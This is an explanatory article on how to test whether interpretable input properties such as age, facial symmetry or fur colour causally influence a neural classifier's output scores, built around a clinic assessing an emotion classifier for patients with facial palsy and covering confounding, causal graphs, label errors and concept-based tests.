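# Testing How Explicit Input Properties Influence a Classifier's Outputs

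## What it means for an input property to influence a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an X-ray or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers today are neural networks. Developers give the network many examples with known labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. Nobody chooses which aspects of the input the network will use. Reimers (2023), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, contrasts this with older programs for recognising skin cancer, in which researchers first designed features with a medical meaning and then trained a simple classifier on them. Anyone could look up which features those programs used, but finding out what a network trained on raw pixels uses requires testing.

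Suppose a clinic treats people with unilateral facial palsy, in which nerve damage leaves one half of the face less mobile than the other. The clinic wants to use an existing emotion classifier trained almost entirely on healthy faces. It needs to know whether the classifier will work on these patients and, if not, which features of their faces cause the errors.

An emotion classifier computes a number for each class, called the output score. *The Power of Properties*, by Büchner, Penzel and colleagues, examines two classifiers that each compute seven scores, one for each of six basic emotions and one for a neutral face. A score may be raw (a logit) or scaled so that all the scores sum to one (softmax), and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A property is a characteristic of the input that a person can interpret, such as age or facial symmetry, and a property value is the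 state it takes in one input, such as 54 years or "electrodes attached". A property can combine several visible features. Büchner and colleagues point out that age shows in a face as wrinkles, hair colour and age spots, so a finding about age concerns all of these features together.

A property influences a classifier if the output scores change when the property's value changes and the rest of the input stays the same. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) take this idea from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that one thing helps to explain another if some manipulation of the first would change the second. Most of the difficulty with this definition comes from the requirement that the rest of the input stay the same.

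### Why accuracy and heat maps leave the question open

The clinic would naturally begin with test accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. For the happy expression, *Facing Asymmetry* (Büchner, Penzel and colleagues, 2024) reports an average accuracy of 97.40% for healthy participants and 58.25% for patients with facial palsy. This gap justifies caution, but it does not show that asymmetry caused it, because other differences between the groups could also have contributed. The researchers recorded the two groups with different camera systems, and 28 of the 36 patients were women, compared with 19 of the 36 healthy participants.

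High accuracy can also mislead. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, altered a collection of cat and dog pictures so that fur colour correlated with species. A network trained on dark cats and light dogs scored 93.92% on test images with the same pairing and 45.78%, worse than random guessing, on images with the pairing reversed. The first test set alone would not have revealed the problem, and Penzel and Denzler could build the second only because they already had fur colour in mind. Accuracy also misses changes in the output that leave the predicted label the same. When they gradually darkened a dog's fur, a network trained on the original pictures kept predicting "dog", although its score for "cat" rose.

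Researchers usually turn next to saliency maps, which are heat maps that score each pixel or patch by its importance to one particular decision. Sani and colleagues applied two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, to a network that sorts birds into nine groups. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the classifier near one image, then colours patches by how much they count for or against the class. SHAP credits each part of the input with the change it makes to the expected prediction. Both methods highlighted pixels on the bird, but wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted wing doesn't show whether the classifier used its shape or its pattern. Sani and colleagues had the same problem with chest X-rays, where effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air around it) can affect the same region.

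Other properties have no pixels of their own. Symmetry is a relation between regions, as Reimers notes, so no single region can represent it. An object's position in the frame is also a relation. The absence of a feature has no pixels either. The white-throated sparrow has a yellow patch between eye and bill that the very similar white-crowned sparrow lacks, and a heat map can mark the patch but not its absence. This limitation is decisive for the clinic because a heat map cannot display facial symmetry.

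There are also doubts about the importance values themselves. Many maps rest on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Reimers constructs a case in which this goes wrong:

P = sin(1000X)/100 + 0.99/(1 + e^(1000Y))

Here X can change the output P by at most 0.01 in either direction, yet its gradient reaches 10 because the sine wave is so steep. Y can move P across nearly its whole range, but its gradient is close to zero except in a narrow band around Y = 0. A gradient map would therefore wrongly rank X above Y for almost every input. Other methods cover part of the image and record how the output changes, but their results depend on the cover. Black boxes, for example, make light areas seem more important than dark ones. Reimers still recommends heat maps for finding a region of interest, after which a person lists the properties that the region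 could carry and tests each one separately.

### Confounders and structural causal models

Confounders complicate the seemingly simpler approach of working with properties directly, by recording their values for a set of images and checking whether the output scores vary with them. A confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. Among children, for example, shoe size and handwriting ability vary together because both depend on age.

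It is easy to make the same mistake with classifiers. Sani and colleagues generated images containing bars, circles and rectangles, with a label that depended only on vertical bars and circles. They made rectangles more likely in images with a circle, so rectangles were correlated with the positive label but did not contribute to it. Even a network that had learned the rule perfectly would produce higher outputs, on average, for images with rectangles. If circles are not among the recorded properties, comparing the average outputs for images with and without rectangles will not reveal the error.

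To keep track of such connections, researchers use structural causal models. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define one as four things: background variables U that factors outside the model determine, variables V inside the model, a function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each inside variable gets its value by a rule of the form

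v ← f(parents of v, background noise)

where the parents are the variables that directly cause it. The arrow is an assignment and runs one way: changing the right-hand side changes the left, but changing the left does nothing to the right. Drawn as a graph, the example of the children has an arrow from age to shoe size and another from age to handwriting, with none between the last two. Compare only children of the same age and the association should vanish.

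Penzel and Denzler draw a graph of this kind for a trained classifier. The true class is connected with the other properties of an image. It also shapes the training data, which determine the weights. The weights and the new image determine the output without noise. The question is whether there is an arrow from the property under study to the output. The true class is a confounder in this graph, so in the collection of dark cats and light dogs, even a network that used only the shape of the ears would give dark animals a higher cat score.

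### Three levels of causal question

An intervention, written do(X = x), stops the confounder from affecting X by replacing the function for X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. The expression P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases that happen to have the value x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after setting X to x in every case.

These two quantities can lead to opposite conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant people have high blood pressure and nobody else does, and doctors mostly prescribe a certain drug to people with that symptom. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant and 30% of the others survive. The drug looks excellent in the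 medical records, where 74% of those who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everybody were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody were, 40% would. The drug looks better in the records because doctors mostly gave it to people who were likely to survive anyway.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association (what goes along with what), intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactual (what would have happened in a particular case had something been different). Reimers illustrates the difference between the last two with a game in which a player guesses the roll of a die. If the player guesses four and the die shows five, the player loses. An intervention that forces the player always to guess five would leave the chance of winning at one in six, but the counterfactual answer is that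 the player would have won this round with a guess of five.

For the clinic, the associational question is whether, among photographs of happy faces, the less symmetrical ones get lower happy scores. The interventional question is how the happy scores change if someone alters only the symmetry of the faces. A counterfactual question is whether one patient's smile, which the classifier labelled "sad", would have been labelled "happy" if that face had been symmetrical.

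Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these levels are distinct for nearly every structural causal model, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem. This means that one generally cannot answer questions at a higher level using only data from a lower one. "Nearly every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having levels that coincide.

A small example shows why more data would not help. Suppose two fair coins, U1 and U2, each with the value 0 or 1, determine whether a patient receives treatment (X) and recovers (Y). In the first model, X equals U1 and Y equals U2, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, X is 1 when the coins agree and 0 otherwise, and Y equals U1, except that a treated patient also recovers when U1 is 0 and U2 is 1. This exception never occurs naturally, because patients receive treatment only when the coins agree.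 Both models therefore produce the same distribution of records, with each combination of treatment and recovery in a quarter of the cases. But if everyone were treated, half of the patients would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that existing data can still often answer an interventional question when combined with justified assumptions about the causal graph. The answer is then only as reliable as the graph. Research on the inner workings of language models needs the same care. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers in this field often report associations in the language of interventions or counterfactuals.

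It is less clear which level of the causal hierarchy an edit to a single photograph belongs to. Penzel and Denzler edit one image at a time and place the result on the interventional level, while Joshi and colleagues call it a counterfactual question whether a change would have altered the outcome for this very input. The distinction matters a great deal in medicine because, as *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* observes, nobody can repeat an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. But anyone can run a trained classifier again, with the same weights, on an altered copy of the same image. It is still uncertain what this particular face would have looked like with two equally mobile halves. If the altered image is wrong about that, the result is wrong too, whichever level one assigns it to.

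### Influence on the output and influence in the world

The emotion on a person's face and the output of an emotion classifier are separate variables, and a property can affect one without the other. If the happy score falls as a face grows older, the older person is not necessarily less happy. Sani and colleagues identified three radiological findings, including effusion, as likely causes of a pneumonia classifier's output. This result is about the network and does not show what causes pneumonia.

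Influence is not a fault in itself. A bird classifier, for example, should respond to wing shape. Büchner and colleagues found that the outputs of both their emotion classifiers varied with age, gender and facial symmetry, but they say such findings do not necessarily indicate harmful bias. Whether an influence is legitimate depends on the task, so someone who knows the task has to judge it.

A property's influence can be global or local. A global effect is an average over a population of inputs (the causal concept effect is one such measure), and a local effect concerns a single input. A property that matters on average may make no difference in a given photograph. Penzel and Denzler note that something may hide it or another visual element may overshadow it. The average effect can also be zero even though every output changes, for example if a change raises the score by 0.2 for half of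 the faces and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half. Even within one image, the effect can change direction. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier applied to a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. The estimated age might rise with the grey and fall again with the white, since some young people bleach their hair. The clinic needs the global effect when it decides whether to adopt the classifier, and the local effect when a doctor doubts the result for a particular patient.

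Nearly every such result is reported with a p-value and an effect size. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the property and the output were unconnected. The effect size is how large the change is, for example in output score. A small p-value does not imply a large effect. For the network trained on dark cats, Penzel and Denzler measured an average change in the score of 0.0109 per editing step for fur colour and 0.00006 for background brightness. Both results had p-values below 0.01, but the first effect was about 180 times as large as the second, and only changing the fur colour ever flipped the label.

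## Choosing properties and measuring them in the data

The clinic worries that an emotion classifier trained on healthy faces may fail on patients with facial palsy. That worry is too vague to test without a variable that has a value for every photograph. Setting up the test means naming a specific property (such as asymmetry between the two halves of the face, rather than "unusual faces"), listing its possible values, choosing how to measure it, and deciding in advance which result would be a problem.

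A property's values may be binary (electrodes attached or not), categorical (which of four cameras took the picture) or continuous (age in years). The type limits which statistical tests apply. Büchner and colleagues list the participant's identification number among their numerical properties, but these numbers only identify people. A test that relies on distances between values would wrongly treat participant 3 as closer to participant 4 than to participant 30.

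It can be a problem when a classifier ignores a property it should use, as well as when it uses one it shouldn't. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, examined classifiers that recognise everyday objects in photographs. They expected the output to depend on an object's size, because large objects are easier to see, but not on its position. The clinic might decide to reject the classifier if asymmetry lowers the happy score of smiling patients by more than 0.1 on average. It should choose that threshold before it sees any results, because afterwards it could easily pick one that suits them.

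### Where candidate properties come from

Experts often already have rules that name properties, such as dermatologists' ABCD rule for suspicious moles and birdwatchers' field guides. The guides list a white throat, along with the yellow patch, as a mark of the white-throated sparrow. Reimers and colleagues measured the fraction of the image that each mark covers and the mark's average hue, which gave them four properties to test. In 120 images, they found no evidence that a bird classifier used any of the four. A weak influence could have gone undetected in so few images, but a network may well separate two classes without the marks that experts rely on.

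Some properties, such as age, weight, gender and diagnosis, come from patient records. Recording conditions are also properties, but they are easier to forget. Büchner and colleagues noted whether electrodes were on the face and which session each image came from, in case participants had learned to perform the expressions. Software can compute other properties from the image, such as the tilt of the line between the eyes.

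If nobody has a hypothesis, outsiders can suggest some. Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *CHIME*, showed heat maps to 58 crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, and asked what was in the highlighted patches. The researchers planted biases so that they could check the answers. They retrained two image classifiers, Inception V3 and SqueezeNet, on pictures of kitchen utensils in which teaspoons lay on yellow backgrounds, dinner cutlery on black and fish slices on green. In another version the planted cue was a shape. The workers named each object with its colour and shape, or broke it down into parts. They produced 565 annotations for 275 images, including a second set of pictures showing bees, ants and mantises.

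Biswas and colleagues pooled the annotations by class and assumed a simple causal graph, in which an object affects the label both directly and through its colour and shape. They then used linear regression to estimate the strength of each effect. For Inception V3, yellow was among the five strongest concepts for teaspoons (0.43) and black among those for cutlery (0.32), but green was not in the top five for fish slices. Planted shapes were harder to recover than colours. "Rectangular" reached only 0.17 for teaspoons, and no shape was in the top five for cutlery. The researchers attributed this to shapes being more ambiguous to define and annotate.

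Some concepts were also false leads, such as "guitar keychain", which ranked third for fish slices. The researchers also checked whether the strongest concepts accompanied correct predictions more often than the weakest did. On average, this held for between 37.5% and 57% of images, depending on the network and on how they built the graph. Only one worker annotated each image, so there is no way to know whether a second person would have seen the same things. The lists are useful as sources of candidates, but each candidate still needs its own test.

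Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can suggest many more candidates. *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 12,848 attributes that might bias a model from captions of everyday photographs, and 3,857 of them passed a filter for social relevance. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to list the concepts in each image separately. A clinic cannot test thousands of properties, and every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so someone has to choose which properties to test. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) adds that a language model's suggestions can be valid but have little in common with people's, and recommends that people check them.

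### How well models label properties

The same models can fill in the property values, which would take a person days for a large collection. Their accuracy varies widely from one property to the next. *EquiSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two human annotators on 600 computer-generated images. On gender and eyeglasses, GPT-4o agreed with each annotator at least 97.8% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. On race, which had five categories, it agreed with one annotator about 95% of the time and with the other 83% to 86% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and because the annotators disagreed about race on a fifth of the images, it is doubtful that every image has a correct label.

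Age is even harder to label. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), GPT-4o's age labels matched one human evaluator's only 23% of the time, and the two human evaluators agreed with each other just under half the time. A clinic that has patients' dates of birth should use those instead of estimating age.

Some models report attributes that are not in the image. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, asked three small open models whether each of 67 attributes, such as a person's hair colour or age group, was present in 8,000 images. The models rarely missed an attribute that people had marked, but they often reported one that people had not. For five attributes, the researchers inspected 50 images each in which all three models reported the attribute but the human label did not. The models were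 right in 64% of the cases for age group but in only 18% for gender, often because they had counted statues, drawings or dolls as people. Agreement among several models therefore does not guarantee that a label is correct. The tendency to over-report is not universal. In *Who Can See Through You?* (2025), which used a GPT model and 100 images, 89% of the attributes that the model reported were also in the human labels, and the model found 86% of those that people had marked.

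Current models have trouble measuring some kinds of property. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected visual questions that three people had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models overall, correctly answered 65.4% of the colour questions and 27.5% of the counting questions in at least one of three attempts. The researchers had removed questions that models already found easy, so these figures don't measure accuracy on ordinary photographs. But they suggest that a model's count of skin lesions needs more checking than its judgement of whether someone is wearing glasses.

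The human labels used for checking also contain errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators re-examined images for which GPT-4o's label had differed from careful human labels. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. Published datasets can have bad labels even for properties that people find easy to judge. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) cites a check of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces, in which two annotators agreed with each other on "no beard" at least 95% of the time but differed widely from the labels supplied with the images. A common precaution, used for the face images in *Face4FairShifts* (2025), is to have at least three people label each image and take the majority label.

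### Whether the measurement captures the property

Consistent labels can still measure the wrong thing. Age combines several visible features, so a classifier that responds only to grey hair will appear to respond to age. Reimers and colleagues consider this result correct, since a combination that contains a relevant property is itself relevant, but it doesn't show which feature is responsible. If the clinic needs to know, someone has to measure hair colour and wrinkles separately. Date of birth is also only a rough guide to what the network receives, because two people aged 54 can look ten years apart.

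Computed measures have a similar weakness. The fraction of an image that a sparrow's yellow patch covers depends on how close the bird was to the camera as well as on the size of the patch. One of the symmetry measures that Büchner and colleagues use compares images of the two halves of the face. A tilted head would make the halves differ, so they first align and crop each picture along the line of the eyes. A lamp on one side of the room would also make the halves differ, and cropping does not correct for that. Photographing the same healthy person under different lamps would show whether lighting changes the measured asymmetry.

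There is another ambiguity that no measurement can resolve. If a classifier's score depends on x³, one can equally well say that it depends on x, because each can be calculated from the other. Reimers and colleagues conclude that no method can or should single out one of them. The same holds for every invertible function, meaning one that can be undone. For example, if either the diameter or the area of a circular mole influences the output, so does the other.

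Recoding that loses information can hide a property's influence. Reimers and colleagues recorded the vertical position of objects both exactly and as "top half" or "bottom half". For one classifier, their test found an influence of the exact position for 51 of 80 object classes, but an influence of the half for only 25. For horizontal position, the numbers were 10 and 1. This can happen when a classifier gives high scores to objects in the middle of the picture and low scores to those near the top and bottom edges, because the two halves then have the same average score. Splitting patients into "under 50" and "50 and over" carries the same risk, so it is better to store the exact value and group it later.

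### What label errors do to a result

Suppose that the average happy score is 0.80 for faces without electrodes and 0.60 for faces with them, a difference of 0.20. Of 1,000 photographs, 500 show electrodes, and the labels are wrong for 10% of each kind. The group labelled "electrodes" then contains 450 faces with electrodes and 50 without, and its average score is

(450 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.80) / 500 = 0.62

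By the same calculation, the other group averages 0.78, so the measured difference is 0.16. Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 photographs show electrodes. With the same error rate, the group labelled "electrodes" has 45 correct members and 95 wrong ones, and the measured difference shrinks to about 0.06. The labels are 90% accurate in both cases, but labelling errors hide a fifth of the effect in the first case and more than two thirds in the second. Models that over-report a property are therefore most harmful when the property is rare.

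Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem when estimating people's exposure to harmful substances. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the usual rule that errors unrelated to the outcome pull estimates towards no effect on average. However, *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* points out that with more than two categories, such errors can also exaggerate an effect, especially when they mix up categories that are not neighbours. According to *Applying the exposome concept in birth cohort research*, when two exposures are both associated with an outcome, the better-measured one is more likely to show the association. If the clinic takes age from its records and wrinkles from a model's labels, age may look more influential just because it is measured more accurately.

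Labelling errors that are related to the classifier's output can make a property appear to have an effect when it has none. For example, glasses might have no influence on a classifier that gives sharp photographs an average score of 0.80 and blurred ones 0.60. Half of the photographs are blurred, and half of the people in each group wear glasses. If the labelling model misses half of the glasses in the blurred photographs, the images labelled "glasses" are mostly sharp and average 0.73, while the rest average 0.68.

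Labels can be good enough for training a network and still be unfit for such comparisons. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026), networks trained on a model's tags came within about 0.5 percentage points of networks trained on human tags on one dataset and 1.4 on another. In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, Zhu and Gligorić (2026) instead used a model's labels for a comparison. They asked whether main characters in 900 clips from the television series *Friends* express negative sentiment more often than supporting characters. According to the human labels, they do. The most accurate set-up, in which GPT-4o-mini labelled the sentiment from the transcript alone, was right 61% of the time but still gave a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. The faulty labels here were for the outcome, but faulty property labels can mislead in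 the same way.

One remedy is to have people label a random sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Zhu and Gligorić use, estimates the model's bias by comparing human and model labels in that sample, then corrects the result for the whole dataset. The correction adds uncertainty. For negative sentiment, the corrected interval ran from −1.0 to 1.5, which includes the true value of 0.27 but also zero. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax this assumption by having an expert re-examine part of the sample. When the ordinary labels were informative, using both sets of labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

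### Defining a property by example images

Some properties are easier to show with examples than to define. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that lets users specify a concept such as "curly" or "striped" with a set of pictures. TCAV feeds the network these pictures and a set of random ones, and records the activations, which are the numbers the network computes at one of its inner layers. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the side with the concept's activations.

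For each picture x of a zebra, TCAV calculates how the zebra logit would change if the activations moved very slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations, and h is the part of the network that turns them into the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

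This spares the user from labelling every test image. Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered to a network's "dumbbell" class using just thirty pictures per concept from a search engine. They also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a high score for grade 1, which was consistent with the network's tendency to mistake grade 1 cases for grade 2.

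But TCAV needs access to the network's inner layers, which a clinic that buys a finished program may not have. The score also reflects only the direction of each change, so a concept that raises every zebra logit by a tiny amount gets the maximum score of 1. Example pictures also contain more than the concept the user intended, so TCAV has the bundling problem too, and a confounder can mislead it. When Kim and colleagues defined "CEO" by pictures and sorted images of stripes by their similarity to it, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the CEO pictures. Comparing a concept with related ones instead of random pictures, such as stripes with dots and meshes, narrows down what the vector represents.

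### Properties that nobody has named

All these tests can only examine properties that someone has named or illustrated. For example, a clinic could measure age, gender and symmetry without error and still not learn that the classifier responds to the headrest behind its patients. Reimers and colleagues call this limitation a drawback of their method, and Büchner and colleagues say that their own list of properties is not exhaustive.

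Researchers can search for candidate properties with other methods, such as heat maps, even if the search is unreliable, as long as they test each candidate separately. Such searches are often unreliable. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions and established whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption. Fifty crowd workers who saw the heat maps judged this correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

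A follow-up test can rule out false candidates, but it cannot find properties that the search missed. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts people name may not be the ones a network uses. A network may also use properties that have no name. Adversarial examples are images with changes that are too small for a person to notice but that change the predicted class. Reimers and colleagues mention them as evidence that networks often rely on complex features that are difficult to interpret.

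## Testing influence with existing data

Suppose the clinic has a few thousand photographs and knows the asymmetry, the true expression and the output scores for each one. An observational test uses these records without altering any images. The clinic doesn't need access to the classifier's weights, and it doesn't have to run the classifier again because the vendor could send the scores. Observational tests also suit properties that are hard to edit, such as the symmetry of a skin lesion, an example given by Reimers and colleagues. Changing the symmetry in a photograph would also change the lesion's area, border and average colour, and there are infinitely many ways to do it, each with its own side effects.

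The drawback of using existing data is confounding. Reimers and colleagues designed a test that removes one confounder present in every such dataset, the true class of the image.

### The graph behind the test

Reimers and colleagues describe machine learning as two functions. A training function turns labelled examples into weights, and an inference function turns those weights and a new input into a prediction. Almost any method that learns from labelled examples fits this description, so the test is not limited to neural networks. Their causal graph has six variables:

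- L, the true label of the new input
- X, the property under study
- Z, all the properties of the input that are independent of X
- the training set
- W, the weights
- P, the prediction, which here means the output score

Arrows run from L to X and from L to Z, because happy faces have different properties from sad ones. A chain of arrows also runs from L to the training set, then to W, then to P. Reimers explains in the thesis that L really stands for the distribution of images with a given label, which supplies both the training images and the new one. This is why the diagram can show L affecting a training set that already exists. An arrow also runs from Z to P, because the classifier must base its output on something. The only unknown is whether there is also an arrow from X to P.

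To find out, Reimers and colleagues use a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The usual wording, given in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024), is that if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. Two variables are dependent if knowing one gives some information about the other. Dependence is broader than correlation, which only measures how well a straight line fits.

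If X and P are dependent, P cannot be the cause, because the image exists before the classifier computes anything. That leaves an influence of X on P or a common cause. The graph contains two routes through a common cause:

X ← L → Z → P

X ← L → training set → W → P

Both routes pass through L, so comparing only images with the same true label blocks them. Any remaining dependence must come from an arrow from X to P. We can therefore test whether the classifier uses X by testing whether X and P are dependent given L. For the clinic, this means checking whether asymmetry and the happy score vary together within each expression, for example among photographs of happy faces. A conditional independence test combines these comparisons, and the best test depends on the data.

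Reimers illustrates the idea with ten linemen and ten receivers from American football. The linemen are much heavier and slower, so weight and sprint time have a correlation of 0.94 across all twenty players. If a classifier sorted the players into these two positions by weight alone, its scores would vary strongly with sprint time too. But within each position, the scores would be almost unrelated to sprint time, because the correlation between weight and sprint time is only −0.11 among the linemen and 0.06 among the receivers.

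### A network with a known answer

Such a test is difficult to check on an ordinary network because nobody knows which properties the network uses. Reimers and colleagues therefore built a network simple enough to interpret directly. It classified small images as either a box or a cross. Dark pixels had a value of 0 and light pixels 0.9, with random noise between 0 and 0.1 added to each.

Seven patterns of three by two pixels appear in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to solve the task. The network had a single filter of the same size. It slid this filter over the image, multiplied the pixel values by six weights at each position, and kept the highest result. So it could learn only one pattern, and anyone could see which one from the weights. After training on 10,000 images, it classified every test image correctly.

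The researchers then treated each pattern as a property, whose value was how well the pattern matched the best-fitting part of the image. All seven properties were almost perfectly correlated with the output. The coefficient of determination (r²), the share of the output's variation that a straight line accounts for, ranged from 0.978 to 1.000. Holding the label fixed distinguished the pattern in the network's filter, which had a p-value of 0.000 to three decimal places, from the other six, which had p-values between 0.384 and 0.980.

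Every box contains all seven patterns, but noise makes some of their pixels slightly lighter in one image than in another. The network's output rises and falls with the noise in the pixels that its filter matches. Without noise, each pattern would have the same value in every box, so no test could have told the seven apart once the label was fixed.

A property must therefore vary within a class for the test to detect its influence. This is a serious restriction, because a network is likely to learn a property that almost always accompanies one class as a shortcut. If a test collection contains only dark cats and light dogs, fur colour barely varies within each species, and a network that relied entirely on fur colour could pass the test. The collection must also include some light cats and dark dogs.

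### Everyday objects and sparrows

Reimers and colleagues next tested two published classifiers, ML-GCN and SRN, on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 object classes. They calculated an object's area as the share of the image it covers and its position from its centre of mass. They tested each property separately for each class, using a method that can also detect curved relationships. Because they ran many tests, they counted a property as relevant only if the p-value was below 0.001.

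| Property | Classes affected, ML-GCN | Classes affected, SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 of 80 | 69 of 80 |
| Vertical position | 51 of 80 | 54 of 80 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Horizontal position | 10 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Left or right half | 1 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 of 80 | 31 of 80 |

At this threshold, chance would produce a false alarm in about 0.08 classes per property, so most of these counts are far too high to be accidents. The low counts for horizontal position also make sense, because ML-GCN was trained on images randomly mirrored from left to right, which should teach a network to ignore the difference between left and right.

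Reimers and colleagues prefer ML-GCN to SRN because it responds to the object's area in more classes and to the object's position in fewer. This is a weak reason, because the number of significant tests doesn't measure how much the scores changed. A classifier that responds to position in 54 classes might do so more weakly than one that responds in 51. Penzel and Denzler similarly complain that the test gives only a yes or a no.

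A negative result also depends on the amount of data. For ML-GCN, area made no detectable difference to seven classes: sheep, elephant, bear, giraffe, kite, toaster and hairdryer. The average object appears in 1,267 images, but toasters and hairdryers appear in fewer than 75. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise these two from their surroundings because it saw few examples. The shortage of images also weakens the test. With 1,267 images and a threshold of 0.001, a simple test for a straight-line relationship has an even chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.09. With 75 images, the correlation would have to be about 0.37 for the same chance. The four animals need another explanation. The researchers speculate that the network recognises them by parts such as the eyes, but they did not test this.

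The null result for the two sparrow species is weaker still. The p-values for the four properties ranged from 0.330 to 0.446, but with only 120 images, a straight-line test at the researchers' threshold of 0.05 would miss a correlation of 0.1 within each species about four times in five. White-crowned sparrows also have no yellow patch, so once the species is fixed, the patch's area varies only among the white-throated sparrows. If the network responds only to whether any yellow is present, its response will be much the same for all the white-throated sparrows, and the test will detect no influence even though the patch decides the label.

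### Properties that vary together within a class

A more basic problem with positive results is the definition of Z. Reimers and colleagues include in Z only properties that are independent of X. Since X and Z both depend on the label, this must mean independent among images with the same label. Real images have many properties that are neither the same as X nor independent of it, and the graph omits them.

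Suppose an emotion classifier responds to wrinkles and ignores hair colour. It gives happy faces a score of 0.80 if they have no wrinkles and 0.60 if they do. In 100 photographs of happy faces, 50 people have grey hair and 40 of these have wrinkles. Of the other 50 people, only 10 have wrinkles. The average scores are:

Grey hair: (40 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.80) / 50 = 0.64

Other hair: (10 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.80) / 50 = 0.76

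Every face has the same true label, yet the averages differ by 0.12. By this test, hair colour would count as an influence on the classifier, although dyeing everyone's hair would not change any score. The averages differ because age causes both grey hair and wrinkles, and the test fixes only one common cause, the true label (expression), while age still varies. *Reality, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2019) explains that, under Reichenbach's principle, a dependence is guaranteed to disappear only if one fixes the complete common cause, meaning all the common causes together.

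The MS COCO results are open to the same doubt. Objects near the horizon of a photograph are usually far away and therefore small, so vertical position and area are likely to vary together within a class. Area mattered for 73 classes, and in some of the 51 classes where vertical position appeared to matter, the network may only be responding to size. Reimers and colleagues held only the label fixed, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

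In the thesis, Reimers at first denies that X and the other properties can have a hidden common cause. The example is a single pixel, with its red value as X and its green value among the other properties. Reimers correctly notes that changing the red value does not automatically change the green one, so neither causes the other. The two values can still have a common cause, though, because a brighter lamp raises both, whatever the photograph's label.

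Reimers concedes that a test of an object's height will come out positive if the classifier actually uses its volume, because the two are correlated in almost all datasets. One of the thesis's replies is that this may be the desired result, since making an object taller usually increases its volume. This is reasonable for height and volume, but not for hair colour and wrinkles, because dyeing someone's hair doesn't change their wrinkles. Reimers also expects few false alarms with complex inputs such as photographs, where many properties are unrelated. Faces don't fit this expectation well, because ageing changes the skin, the hair and the shape of the face together.

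A more useful suggestion is to replace the height h with the part of it that the volume v does not predict:

h − E(h | v)

Here E(h | v) is the average height of objects with volume v, so the new property measures how much taller an object is than average for its volume. Reimers notes that this works only if height and volume are related in the same way throughout the data. A simpler alternative is to hold the second property fixed along with the label. In the happy faces example, people with wrinkles score 0.60 whatever their hair colour, so the false effect disappears.

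Both remedies require someone to think of the second property and measure it well. If the wrinkle labels are wrong for 10% of people with wrinkles and 10% of people without, the group labelled "wrinkled" contains 37 grey-haired people, one of whom has no wrinkles, and 13 others, four of whom have none. The grey-haired people have an average score of about 0.61, and the others about 0.66. Nearly half of the false effect of hair colour remains even though the analysis controls for the wrinkle labels.

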